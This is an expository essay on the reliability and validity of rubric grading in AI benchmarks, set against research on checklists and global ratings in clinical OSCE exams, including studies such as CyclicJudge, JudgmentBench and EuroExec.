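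Evidence from *GIM* (2026), an actual rubric benchmark, is more encouraging. Five model graders agreed closely on individual criteria, with an average kappa of 0.816, and ability estimates for the tested models correlated at 0.996 across graders. Agreement was highest for quantitative reasoning, where answers are easy to verify, and lowest for more subjective criteria. Still, changing the grader moved one model by five places in the ranking.

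In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models grade one another on MT-Bench and on MindEval, a set of 50 simulated mental health conversations. On MT-Bench, GPT-5.2 gave Gemini 3 Flash 8.20 out of 10 and a small Qwen model 6.09, but the Qwen model gave both Gemini and itself 8.02. Zhu and colleagues suspect that it prefers its own answers. However, it gave all five models between 7.87 and 8.02, so it may have been unable to tell good answers from bad. Anand found that self-preference explained at most 4.8% of the variance from graders favouring particular systems.

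When one randomly chosen grader marked everything on MT-Bench, the top model differed from the full panel's choice 51% of the time. Zhu and colleagues reduced this to 20% by rotating the five graders across tasks, without adding verdicts. On MindEval, the rate fell from 20% to zero. Rotation has the same advantage as an OSCE, where different examiners see the same student. In the invented example, three graders who each marked a third of the 500 tasks would reach 0.80, almost as good as the 0.82 they would reach if each marked all 500. All models' answers to a given task must still go to the same grader, or differences in strictness will distort the comparison.

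Graders from the same company are a poorer choice for such a panel. In a separate test with five open-weight models, Anand found that graders from different model families disagreed about twice as much as graders from the same family, which suggests that models in the same family share many of their biases.

Anand tested whether larger panels also come closer to expert judgment, using news summaries that experts had rated and going from 10 tasks and one grader to 50 tasks and nine graders. The coefficient rose from 0.711 to 0.959, but Kendall's tau between the graders' and experts' rankings of the systems rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. Tau did not improve further over the last few increases in size.

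### What a bootstrap interval leaves out

Benchmarks often report a margin of error calculated by bootstrapping. For a benchmark of 500 tasks, this means drawing 500 tasks at random from the list, allowing repeats, and recalculating the score. Repeating this thousands of times gives a range of scores, and the middle 95% is the margin of error.

This interval covers chance in the choice of tasks and random noise in individual answers and verdicts, because that noise also makes scores vary from task to task. If a different author wrote each task's rubric, the interval also covers much of the variation between authors. But every draw uses verdicts from the same grader, so the interval doesn't show how the result would change with a different grader.

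In the invented example with 500 tasks and one grader, the error variance is 2.32, but the bootstrap estimate includes only 0.32 of it. The interval for the difference between two models should therefore be √(2.32 ÷ 0.32), or 2.7, times as wide as the bootstrap interval. With 5,000 tasks it should be eight times as wide, because adding tasks narrows the bootstrap interval without reducing the grader's bias.

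Measurements on real benchmarks show errors of a similar size. Anand found that intervals from resampling tasks alone were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications, one of them a safety benchmark. In comparisons of chatbots, 95% confidence intervals contained the correct value less and less often as Messing added data.

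On the safety benchmark, three graders judged 141 answers from four models. Differences between the graders, including how they responded to particular answers and prompts, accounted for 73% of the error variance in the average score. Part of this arises because some graders are stricter overall, which affects how safe the models appear but not which one looks safest. Using three graders and three wordings of the grading prompt would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Using five wordings and repeating every verdict eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

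Some benchmarks include repeated runs in their margin of error. *L2-Bench* (2026), which uses rubrics to assess models on language teaching, combines variation between its 1,000 tasks with variation between runs of the same task. Repeated runs measure random noise but not a grader's bias, and they can miss the noise too if the software reuses stored responses. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated verdicts were at first exact copies for this reason. If Anand hadn't noticed, the graders would have seemed perfectly consistent.

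### Why close models need more

The coefficient measures real differences between models relative to error, so it depends on which models are tested. The mix of students in the veterinary exam raised its coefficient. Half had spent 120 hours in dedicated clinical skills training and the other half only 15, which made them easier to tell apart than students from a single class would have been.

In the invented example, V(model) is 4, so the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. If a developer compares only the best models and the standard deviation falls to 1 point, V(model) falls to 1. With 500 tasks and three graders, the coefficient then drops from 0.82 to 0.52, even though the grading hasn't changed. Restoring it to 0.82 would take about 2,000 tasks and 12 graders, or 16 times as many verdicts. Fewer could be enough if graders also differ less in how they treat similar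 models.

For a comparison of two particular models, the smallest difference that stands out from the error is more useful than the coefficient:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

The 2 accounts for error in both models' scores. With 500 tasks, the smallest detectable difference is 4.2 points with one grader and 2.6 with three. One grader could therefore separate models 10 points apart, but even three could not reliably separate models 2 points apart.

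In Anand's results, neighbours in the ranking of ten leading models differed by only about 0.01 points on the scale from 0 to 5. One grader would put such a pair in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, which is hardly better than chance, and three graders would do little better.

Anand also collected 17 claimed improvements on MT-Bench from published papers. Converted to the same scale, the median improvement was 0.17 points, while the smallest detectable difference with one grader and all 80 questions was 0.54. None of the 17 reached that threshold, which comes from the panel of nine graders and would probably be lower with only the six current ones. Some of the improvements may well be real, but one grader's scores on 80 questions are too imprecise to show it.

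## What did clinical exams learn about checklists, overall ratings and gaming?

More stations and more examiners make an exam's results more repeatable, but they don't fix checklists that give points for the wrong things. A 1999 comparison of students and practising doctors suggested that OSCE checklists were doing this.

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students on hospital placements), 14 family practice residents and 14 practising family physicians. Each conducted two 15-minute psychiatric interviews with actors playing patients, and examiners scored them with both a checklist and a global rating. The family physicians got higher global ratings than the clerks and residents, but lower checklist scores.

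### Why experience might lower a checklist score

The usual explanation is that experienced doctors ask fewer, better-chosen questions, and they lose a point for every question they skip on a checklist written for thoroughness. A physician may suspect a diagnosis within minutes and then ask only what would confirm it or rule it out, while a student who doesn't yet know which answers matter asks about everything. Read and colleagues cite research in which advanced trainees skipped steps and took shortcuts.

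Suppose a checklist for chest pain has 20 questions, but only six help distinguish a heart attack from acid reflux. The figures below are invented.

| | Student | Experienced physician |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 questions | 16 asked (80%) | 9 asked (45%) |
| The six that separate the diagnoses | 4 asked (67%) | 6 asked (100%) |

The student scores much higher than the physician on the full list, even though the physician asked every question that matters for the diagnosis. The points are added up, so the student's routine questions make up for the two important ones the student forgot.

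In a follow-up study, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures to capture the characteristics of expertise*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) looked for this difference in what doctors say. They filmed groups of the same sizes in two 15-minute interviews and classified every utterance as a question, an empathic comment, a summary and so on. Questions made up 76% of the clerks' utterances and 67% of the experts'. The patterns over the course of an interview also looked different, but only the use of summary statements differed significantly between the groups. Hodges and colleagues concluded that the signs of expertise were too subtle to measure by counting.

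The follow-up only weakly supports the explanation. It also couldn't show that the experts chose better questions, because the researchers classified each utterance by type but didn't record how useful it was for the diagnosis.

Examiners can often see that a family physician is older and more at ease than a student, which may also have raised the physicians' global ratings in the 1999 study. This would not explain why their checklist scores were lower.

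In AI evaluation, the physicians who wrote answers for ClinConsensus also met only about a third of its criteria on average. The parallel with the OSCE result is partial because this average doesn't show whether experienced physicians meet fewer criteria than junior ones, which was the surprising part of that result.

### Later studies with more stations

The 1999 result comes from 42 people and two cases. In 2019, Wood and Pugh re-examined what they called the "doctrine" that checklists are insensitive to expertise. They analysed 27 stations from three sittings of an exam for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training. Only one station showed ratings rising with training while checklist scores did not. At 13 stations, both rose equally, and the other 13 fit neither pattern. Wood and Pugh concluded that checklists were as sensitive to training as rating scales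 at most stations.

Their study is strong evidence against the general claim that checklists cannot detect growing skill, but weaker evidence about practising doctors, because even fourth-year residents are still in training and sitting exams. The family physicians in the earlier study had finished training and may have lost the habit of asking every question. Both results could therefore be right if checklist scores rise during training and fall after some years of practice.

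A larger body of research also favours checklists more than the 1999 result suggests. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) cites a 2015 systematic review by Ilgen and colleagues of 45 studies that used both checklists and overall ratings in simulated clinical tasks. Scores on the two correlated at 0.76 on average, so they shared about 58% of their variance. The review also pooled reliability estimates.

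| Consistency across | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Items on the form | 0.66 | 0.92 |

Examiners agreed with each other about equally well whether they used checklists or global ratings. Global ratings were more consistent across stations, although the confidence intervals overlapped slightly. The high consistency across items is harder to interpret, since a halo effect would also produce it. The review concluded that checklists distinguished between trainees better than earlier work had suggested, but that global ratings might capture finer aspects of expertise. It also noted that checklists are less practical because every task needs its own, while one rating form can serve many tasks.

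Of the 45 studies, 41 concerned surgery, endoscopy, resuscitation or anaesthesia, where an expert has to carry out most of the same steps as a beginner. A surgeon can't leave out a stitch the way a psychiatrist can leave out a question, so the review provides little evidence about interviews, where the puzzling result arose.

*Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments*, a study of simulated emergencies in children, has the same limitation. Scores on both instruments rose slightly but significantly with each level of training, and agreement between examiners was above 0.9 for both. In a 2026 Rwandan comparison of the two methods, Ibrahim and colleagues still describe the best scoring system as debatable.

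Together, the studies suggest that checklist scores usually rise as trainees progress, but that a long checklist can underrate an experienced doctor in an interview where asking fewer questions is a sign of skill. This is a narrower claim than the title of the 1999 paper makes.

### Which instrument ranks candidates more consistently?

Much of the case for global ratings comes from an exam of technical skill. In Regehr and colleagues (1998), 53 surgical residents performed simulated operations at eight 15-minute stations. At each station, one surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave a global rating, while another gave only a global rating.

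Reliability across stations was 0.79 for the checklist, 0.89 for the rating given after it and 0.85 for the rating given on its own. An exam scored by checklist would need about 12 stations to reach the 0.85 that ratings alone reached with eight, according to the standard formula for lengthening a test.

The global ratings also agreed better with other signs of skill. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variance in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeon's global rating increased this to 71%. Regehr and colleagues found a very similar pattern when they used the scores to predict separate evaluations of the finished operations. This second comparison is more convincing, because examiners may give higher ratings to residents they recognise as senior.

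A smaller study found no such advantage. Cunnington and colleagues (1996) examined 96 medical students at eight stations, grading 39 with checklists and 57 with a single global rating per station. The two methods were equally reliable and correlated about equally with a multiple-choice test. They still thought global ratings might be superior because of what their title calls "the risks of thoroughness", but they based this on an argument about validity, not on their results.

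The veterinary study by Read and colleagues found that scores were more reliable with ratings than with checklists, especially among novice examiners. Among experienced examiners, reliability for the whole set of scores was 0.76 with checklists and 0.86 with ratings. Among novices, it was 0.42 with checklists and 0.70 with ratings. The rating form was more detailed than a single overall grade, with six to eight dimensions, such as efficiency of movement, each scored on a five-point scale.

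Students also scored higher on the checklists, averaging 77% compared with about 67% on the rating form. Read and colleagues point out that a student who fumbles a step before getting it right receives the same tick as one who does it quickly and well. The rating form let examiners score these students differently.

The examiners always completed the checklist first, and going through the performance step by step may have made their ratings more consistent. This effect seems small, because ratings in the surgical exam were nearly as reliable without a checklist as after one.

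The reliability figures also leave out differences in examiners' strictness. Among the experienced veterinary examiners, general strictness accounted for 4% of the variance in checklist scores but 16% in ratings. Strictness matters when a school runs parallel groups with different examiners. The published variance components allow a calculation for an exam with eight stations and one experienced examiner at each.

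| Who examines the students | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|
| The same examiners for everyone | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Different examiners for each student | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Global ratings still score higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07. If each student had a different examiner, who marked them at all eight stations, the two methods would be nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.53.

A checklist doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Assessing the assessment in emergency care training*, eight raters watched films of 22 residents. Their intraclass correlation was only 0.30 for whether the residents performed the steps correctly and 0.39 for whether they did so in time. Judging whether a step was correct or timely takes more interpretation than judging whether it happened. Model graders of research plans showed a similar contrast.

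### Shorter lists, grouped items and weights

If checklists give too much credit for routine questions, one remedy is to remove those questions. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, started with six cases whose checklists had about 20 items each. Four clinicians picked the items that help decide between competing diagnoses, like the six questions in the chest pain example. The researchers then compared 155 final-year students' scores on the long and short lists.

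| | Long checklist | Short checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the actors' marking (kappa) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Average item discrimination | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Internal consistency | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Generalizability coefficient | 0.504 | 0.533 |

Item discrimination, which is how well success on one item goes along with a high overall score, rose considerably. Internal consistency also rose, even though a shorter test is normally less consistent. Yudkowsky and colleagues conclude that items students perform without thinking add noise unrelated to clinical reasoning.

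The last row matters most for an exam result, and it hardly changed with the shorter lists. If the coefficients describe the six-case exam, reaching a coefficient of 0.8 would take about 24 cases with the long lists and 21 with the short ones. Case specificity remains a problem however good the checklist is. The comparison is also based on how consistent the scores are, so it doesn't show directly that students who scored high on the short lists were better diagnosticians.

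Which items a checklist includes seems to matter more than how many it has. In an exam for 45 internal medicine residents, dependable scores required 15 stations, and removing checklist items that didn't help distinguish between diagnoses left that number unchanged. It fell to 11 only when the remaining items also had research evidence behind them.

Exam designers have also changed what counts as an item. In a key-features checklist, examiners mark only the essential elements of a task. Designers may group several related actions into one item, which Homer and colleagues call chunking. In the final-year exam they studied in Leeds, a typical 12-minute station had 13 items, some grouped and scored at three levels.

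The weights reflected both importance and quality. Hand hygiene earned 2 points if adequate and 0 if not. Exploring the strain on a patient's carer earned 0, 2 or 4. A grouped item on falls and the risk of pressure ulcers earned 0, 1 or 4, so an adequate performance got only a quarter of the points. This makes it harder to score well by covering everything superficially.

AI rubrics, including PRBench's, mostly split tasks into single points instead of grouping related actions. OSCEs group actions partly because examiners have to watch and mark at the same time, and a long list of separate actions makes this harder. A model grader can reread the answer for every criterion. But when everything is split up, an answer can earn points for fragments that are of little use without the rest.

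To find out whether weights matter, Homer and colleagues rescored the exam with every item worth one point. The examiners had marked the items with letters and didn't know the weights, so the change couldn't have affected their judgments. Eight candidates (3%) got a different result. Five met the standard only under the one-point scheme, and three only under the original weights. Candidates who fell short of the standard had to sit 12 more stations.

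Homer and colleagues estimate that the effect reached about 30% of borderline candidates, assuming that this group makes up a tenth of the class and that all the changes fall within it. Removing the weights barely changed measures of quality for the whole exam. Reliability went from 0.69 to 0.68, and the typical share of variance that checklist scores had in common with examiners' overall grades went from 53% to 51%. This fits older research, which found that weights make little difference to reliability or pass rates.

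Weights can therefore decide the result for a few individuals without making the exam noticeably more or less reliable. The study doesn't establish which scheme gave the right result in the eight cases that changed. The simple scheme also gave no partial credit on the three-level items, which may explain some of the changes, rather than the weights.

### Using the gap to find a faulty station

When examiners give both a checklist score and an overall grade, a school can look for stations where the two conflict. Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, developed a test for this. For each station, the school estimates the checklist score that corresponds to a "borderline" grade and uses it as the pass mark. It then counts the students who passed on one measure but not the other. At one station with 230 students, the counts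 were as follows.

| | Clear pass or better from the examiner | Borderline or fail from the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on the checklist | 166 | 26 |
| Failed on the checklist | 9 | 29 |

The 26 students in the top right had enough points, but their examiners did not consider them clear passes. The nine in the bottom left had the opposite problem. The test compares these two numbers:

disparity = (26 − 9)² ÷ (0.1 × 230) = 12.6

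The 0.1 means the school tolerates conflicting results for 10% of the class. Pell and colleagues recommend investigating a station if the value is 4 or more. Over four years, 15% to 20% of their stations had a substantial disparity of this kind, a lopsided split between passes and failures among borderline students, or both.

If many students have good checklist scores but poor grades, the checklist may omit something that examiners care about, such as safe or professional behaviour. At a station on a doctor's legal duties after a patient's death, 25 students had this result and only four had the reverse. At another station, 25 students failed on the checklist although the examiner gave them a clear pass, and eight had the reverse result. The examiners there were probably judging qualities that the checklist didn't cover.

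The test can find problems that a correlation misses. For example, one station had an acceptable relationship between scores and grades, but its disparity was 4.5 and examiners rated one student in six as borderline.

However, this measure can miss errors that cancel out. If 20 students were misclassified in each direction, the difference would be zero and the station would look perfect. The result also depends on how the school counts borderline grades. All 26 students in the top right of the table were borderline. If the school counted borderline as a pass, nobody would have passed on the checklist and failed with the examiner, while 31 students would have failed on the checklist and passed with the examiner. The station would still be flagged, but the gap would be in the opposite direction.

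A conflict between the measures also doesn't show which one is wrong. The examiner may have been unfair, or may not have understood what the station was supposed to test. Pell and colleagues therefore treat the value as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of what went wrong.

Some disparity between checklist scores and global ratings is normal, because how closely they match varies widely even within the same exam. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* (Khan and Khan, 2025) analysed 20 stations completed by 93 Saudi students. The two scores shared between 35% and 87% of their variance, depending on the station. The figure was lowest at an examination station where the average score was 98%, which left little variation to compare. But it was also only 40% to 45% at three of the five history-taking stations, where average scores were between 65% and 74%.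 Khan and Khan suggest using the checklist to decide who passes and the global rating for borderline cases.

A rubric developer could run the same check by asking experts for an overall grade on a sample of replies. The check would work best for a rubric that grades many replies, because a table like the one above needs dozens.

### Performing for the mark sheet

Candidates know that examiners use checklists, and they can often guess what is on them. Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith (2019), in *Fourth-year medical students' experiences of diagnostic consultations*, filmed 12 students in 21 practice consultations that closely resembled OSCE stations. Each student then watched the recordings and explained what they had been thinking.

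One student asked questions that didn't help with the diagnosis, because each might be "a mark on the sheet". Another kept asking questions after working out what was wrong. A third expected to get full marks by memorising a list for every likely station, and said this was no good for diagnostic thinking. A fourth mentally ticked off family history when a patient mentioned a family event, then moved on.

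The students also looked for clues in the exam itself, using reasoning that would not work with real patients. They assumed that if the room contained a heart tracing, there was something to find on it. If one station had covered heart problems, they expected the next to be about something else. If a history seemed too simple, they thought there must be more to it.

Actors who play patients tell similar stories. Corrigan, Reid and McKeown (2021) interviewed seven of them for *Why didn't they see my scars?*. The title refers to an actor with two large abdominal scars who heard one student after another say there were none. Two actors remembered students responding to the news of a parent's death with "good" or "fantastic". Another worried about a student who spent a long time comforting a dying patient, because the examiner wasn't giving him ticks for kindness. Examiners interviewed for *OSCE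 rater cognition* also complained of students who followed a mental list instead of responding to the patient.

These accounts show that some students perform for the checklist, but not how many do so or how many marks they gain. Witheridge and colleagues interviewed volunteers from one medical school about a practice session that didn't count towards a grade. The actors naturally remembered the most striking cases. An irrelevant question isn't always an attempt to gain marks, because several students said they had learned to ask certain questions without knowing why.

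Fewer studies have measured the effects of gaming. Research on OSCEs has found that students behave differently depending on how they believe they are being scored, a question McIlroy and colleagues studied in 2002. But this change in behavior doesn't necessarily earn students higher scores than their skill deserves.

Leaks are a closer test of that, because they give some students advance knowledge without making them better clinicians. In one experiment, 76 third-year students took an eight-station exam after receiving either no information, a list of the topics or detailed information about the content. The group with detailed information had the highest total scores.

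A real leak had less effect. Of 60 fifth-year students, 20 had received information about the exam in advance, but their overall marks did not differ significantly from those of the other 40. The groups differed at four stations, though neither did better at all four. With so few students, the study could have missed a modest benefit. *The effect of defined violations of test security on admissions outcomes* describes the results of such studies as mixed. How much students gain probably depends on how exact the information is and whether they have time to rehearse. The effect on a model trained on rubric scores has to be measured separately, because training can repeat the rehearsal thousands of times.

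Exam boards have tried to remove the incentive to game checklists. According to Pell and colleagues, the main US licensing exam dropped its history-taking checklist because it distinguished poorly between strong and weak candidates. ECFMG, the body that certifies foreign-trained doctors in the United States, warned candidates in its *Test-taking Reminders for Step 2 Clinical Skills (CS) Examinees* (2012) that unfocused history questions might lower their score. The notice gives no figures on whether candidates became more focused as a result.

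Overall ratings remove the direct reward for asking extra questions, but candidates can game them too. Corrigan and colleagues spoke to actors who each gave students an overall mark, and one would advise students to sound confident "even if you don't know what you're talking about". If a confident manner impresses examiners at every station, it will also make overall ratings more consistent across stations. This could explain part of the higher reliability of ratings in the surgical exam.

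## Do rubric scores put model answers in the right order?

In a clinical exam, nobody knows the students' true order, so when checklist scores and overall ratings conflict, it is hard to tell which is right. With language models, researchers can deliberately produce answers of different quality and see which grading method recovers the intended order. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *JudgmentBench* with 51 lawyers and 30 legal tasks. The lawyers recovered the order far better by comparing answers in pairs than by scoring them with expert-written rubrics.

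### Scoring and comparing legal answers

The tasks came from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. They included advising a client on the terms of a merger agreement and drafting questions for prospective jurors. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, and other experts had reviewed it. Answers earned points for substance, structure and style, and lost points for faults such as invented facts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to produce "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance.

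For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. Yang and colleagues collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments this way.

| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual comparisons in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
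| Tasks with "excellent" above "intermediate", all lawyers pooled | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlation in the first row is Spearman's. For three quality levels without ties, it is

1 − (sum of d²) ÷ 4

where d is the difference between a level's intended rank and the rank the lawyers gave it. The correct order gives 1, swapping two neighbours gives 0.5, and a complete reversal gives −1. Guessing would average zero, so 0.150 is little better than chance.

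The gap between 0.908 and 0.150 overstates how much the methods differ for a single lawyer. Yang and colleagues pooled all the judgments on a task before ranking the levels, about 17 per pair. If each judgment is right 67% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54% of the time, the majority is right only about 64%. Pooling therefore turns a modest individual advantage into a nearly perfect ranking. A lawyer comparing two answers still preferred the one from the lower level a third of the time.

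### Length, ties and deductions

The better answers were also longer. In 99.3% of the original comparisons, the longer answer was the one from the higher level. An "excellent" answer was typically twice as long as an "intermediate" one.

To see how much this mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. They kept the excellent answer in each pair but replaced the weaker one with a newly generated version that was longer than the excellent answer. The lawyers had originally preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time, but they preferred it only 43.7% of the time after the change.

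The researchers split the original preference into a part that goes with length (L) and a part that doesn't (Q), assuming that being shorter hurts an answer as much as being longer helps it:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0 percentage points, so about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for excellent answers was associated with length. They would have chosen the excellent answer about 57% of the time if both answers had been the same length. That is slightly above the 54.2% for rubrics, although the two figures come from different sets of pairs.

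The experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage of comparison comes from recognising good legal work and how much from preferring long documents. A preference for length isn't necessarily a bias, because a legal answer that covers exceptions and competing readings has to be longer, and the rewritten weak answers may have improved when the model had more room.

Separately, rubrics did poorly because their criteria usually didn't distinguish between better and worse answers. Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on each criterion that awards points, and about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Excellent answers earned more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the criteria concerned the six qualities, but mostly completeness. An answer can earn a completeness point by mentioning an issue,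 even if it analyses the issue badly.

Deductions caused further trouble when GPT-5.4 did the grading.

| GPT-5.4's average points | Intermediate | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points earned | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Deductions | −1.9 | −2.3 | −3.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

The better answers earned more points but also lost more, perhaps because longer answers contain more to object to. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked the excellent level above the intermediate one in 83% of tasks, up from 37% with them. Removing the deductions changed the lawyers' rankings little.

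All eight model graders in the study ordered answers more accurately by comparing them than by scoring them with a rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the answer from the higher level 89.0% of the time when comparing, but gave that answer the higher rubric score only 46.5% of the time. This is weak evidence that it recognised legal quality, since always picking the longer answer would have been right 99.3% of the time.

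### Objections to the experiment

In *SoK*, a review of methods for grading written legal answers, Nagl (2026) calls comparison the strongest challenge to rubrics but has two objections to the experiment. The first is that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real answers differ more in which legal issues they address, and rubrics are good at capturing this. If an answer analyses one issue brilliantly but misses another, a list of issues would reveal the gap, while someone comparing two long documents might not notice it.

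Yang and colleagues partly addressed this by generating answers that were strong on some qualities and weak on others. Model graders again did better when comparing answers. However, no lawyers judged these mixed answers, which still differed in general qualities rather than in the issues they covered.

Nagl also objects that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. The result may therefore apply more to these 30 rubrics than to rubrics in general. They had between 2 and 26 criteria, and two or three criteria can hardly separate three levels of quality. But specialists had written and reviewed the rubrics for a commercial benchmark, so they are probably no worse than many rubrics in use. When two lawyers scored the same answer, they agreed only moderately (0.442), so part of the problem was inconsistent scoring.

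Rubrics did better on real student work in a study, reviewed by Nagl, of four American law exams. GPT-5 graded 205 answers, and its scores correlated with the professors' grades at 0.78 to 0.93 when it had the professor's rubric and at 0.66 to 0.80 without it. Having the model compare answers in pairs with the rubric brought no further improvement. These correlations show that the model could reproduce a professor's marking using that professor's own criteria, but not that the criteria were right.

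### What a ranking can't provide

Even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether any of the answers is good enough to use. If all three answers to a legal question contain a serious mistake, one of them will still rank first. Nagl points out that an exam grade based on comparison would also depend on who else took the exam, and that a preference alone gives the candidate no reasons for the grade. German examination law requires examiners to give the essential reasons.

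*EuroExec*, the benchmark of business decisions, shows that a top-ranked model can still fail many tasks. Arnal and colleagues counted a task as solved if an answer met at least 60% of its checklist and averaged at least 3 out of 5 on general ratings. Anthropic's Fable 5 came first on every measure, and experts ranked its answer first among those of six models about half the time. Yet it solved only 56.9% of the tasks, which rankings alone would not have shown.

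The meaning of a pass mark depends on the checklist. Human experts solved 92.4% of a subset of 33 tasks, but the same experts had written the checklists. They had also reworked their questions and checklists, over about 30 attempts on average, until a model met no more than 60% of the items. Both steps favour the human answers. The blind rankings, in which judges placed the human answer first 74% of the time, are better evidence that the experts were ahead. On *ClinConsensus*, the average physician would fail at a 60% threshold.

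Rubrics can also help developers diagnose why an answer lost a comparison. Verdicts on separate criteria can show whether it cited the wrong law, left out an exception or was simply shorter, which the comparison result alone doesn't show. Yang and colleagues suggest having experts consult a rubric while they compare answers.

In *EuroExec*, Arnal and colleagues found nearly the same order of six models with the checklist, the ratings and the rankings. This is more encouraging for rubrics than *JudgmentBench*, but the six models in *EuroExec* probably differ in more ways than the one model that *JudgmentBench* tested under three sets of instructions, and the *EuroExec* averages cover 413 tasks. The same experts also filled in all three forms for each answer, so a halo effect could have influenced every score. On individual tasks, an expert's checklist scores and preferences agreed less on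 the order of the answers, with a Kendall's tau of 0.67.

### Yes/no questions and rating scales

A rubric's form affects how well it detects differences. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) describes a Google study of answers about diabetes, heart disease and obesity. The researchers broke a form of complex questions, many with rating scales, into a larger number of precise yes/no questions. Graders agreed more closely on the yes/no version.

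The longer form took people too long, so the researchers had Gemini, Google's model, select the questions relevant to each case. Its selections matched those of three medical experts 77% of the time. The shortened form kept the higher agreement and took about half as long as the rating scales.

Higher agreement alone would be weak evidence of a better measure because, as Nagl notes, coarser labels can raise agreement partly by discarding information. For example, two graders who give an answer a 4 and a 5 will agree if the only choices are "acceptable" and "unacceptable". But the yes/no questions also detected differences in quality better. Ten of these questions produce 11 possible totals, so the total can be finer than a five-point scale even though each verdict is coarser.

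The researchers tested this with data from 141 people with conditions such as diabetes and severe obesity. A model answered health questions for each person twice, once with all the data and once with important measurements removed and an instruction not to use personal health data. An automated grader using the yes/no questions consistently scored the first answer higher. With rating scales, the difference was smaller and sometimes absent.

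In this experiment, as in *JudgmentBench*, the researchers knew which answer should be better. The rubric worked this time, probably because the weaker answers lacked something specific that graders could check with yes/no questions. It is easier to write a criterion for whether an answer uses someone's blood sugar reading than for whether a legal argument has enough depth. The Google study compared yes/no questions only with rating scales, so it can't show whether direct comparison would have worked even better.

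### Missing quality and irrelevant points

Test researchers distinguish two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out part of what it should measure. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores vary because of something the test isn't meant to measure.

A Polish study in Nagl's review is an example of the first. Models wrote three judgments for the exam that admits people to the country's public procurement appeals board. A model grader with the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental legal errors. The grader may have missed the errors, but the criteria also apparently gave so many points for other features of a sound judgment that a fatal error could not outweigh them. Answer B in the feverish father example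 showed the same weakness in the criteria.

*OmniVCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of the second threat. The benchmark tests how well models interpret figures from cell biology papers, and its hardest tasks require a hypothesis that fits the evidence. The original checklist also gave points for discussing competing explanations and the limits of the evidence, even when this wasn't part of the question, so a model could lose points despite proposing an excellent hypothesis.

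Li and colleagues wrote another rubric for scoring only whether the hypothesis was faithful to the observations, scientifically plausible and specific enough to test. Two cell biologists then used both rubrics to score the same 72 answers from three models. Their agreement, measured with a weighted kappa, which treats a large disagreement as worse than a small one, was 0.77 with the new rubric but only 0.47 with the original. A measure of agreement between two experts therefore applies only to the rubric they used.

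The change also raised the best model's scores. GPT-5.6-sol averaged 2.76 out of 5 on hypothesis tasks in the full benchmark, which Li and colleagues interpret as weakness in arguing from evidence. With the new rubric, the two biologists' average scores for its answers to 24 of those tasks were 4.75 and 4.83. On answers they had scored with both rubrics, one biologist gave it 0.8 points more with the new rubric and the other gave it 1.75 more.

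Even so, the three models stayed in the same order under both rubrics. They were far apart, since the other two were much smaller open models, so this doesn't show that closely matched models would also stay in the same order. For models this far apart, a flawed rubric can still identify the best one while giving a misleading impression of how good it is.

### Whole systems, single answers and the top of the scale

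In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested how well benchmark scores match expert preferences for long research reports. They used ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions. Its score averages four measures: how many of the necessary points on a model-written rubric the report covers, relevance, and two measures of citation quality. Experts ranked sets of three reports on the same question, and a second expert also ranked each set.

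| | All judgments | Where the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the six systems (tau) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Order of individual reports (tau) | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Score and expert favour the same report | 51.6% | 62.4% |

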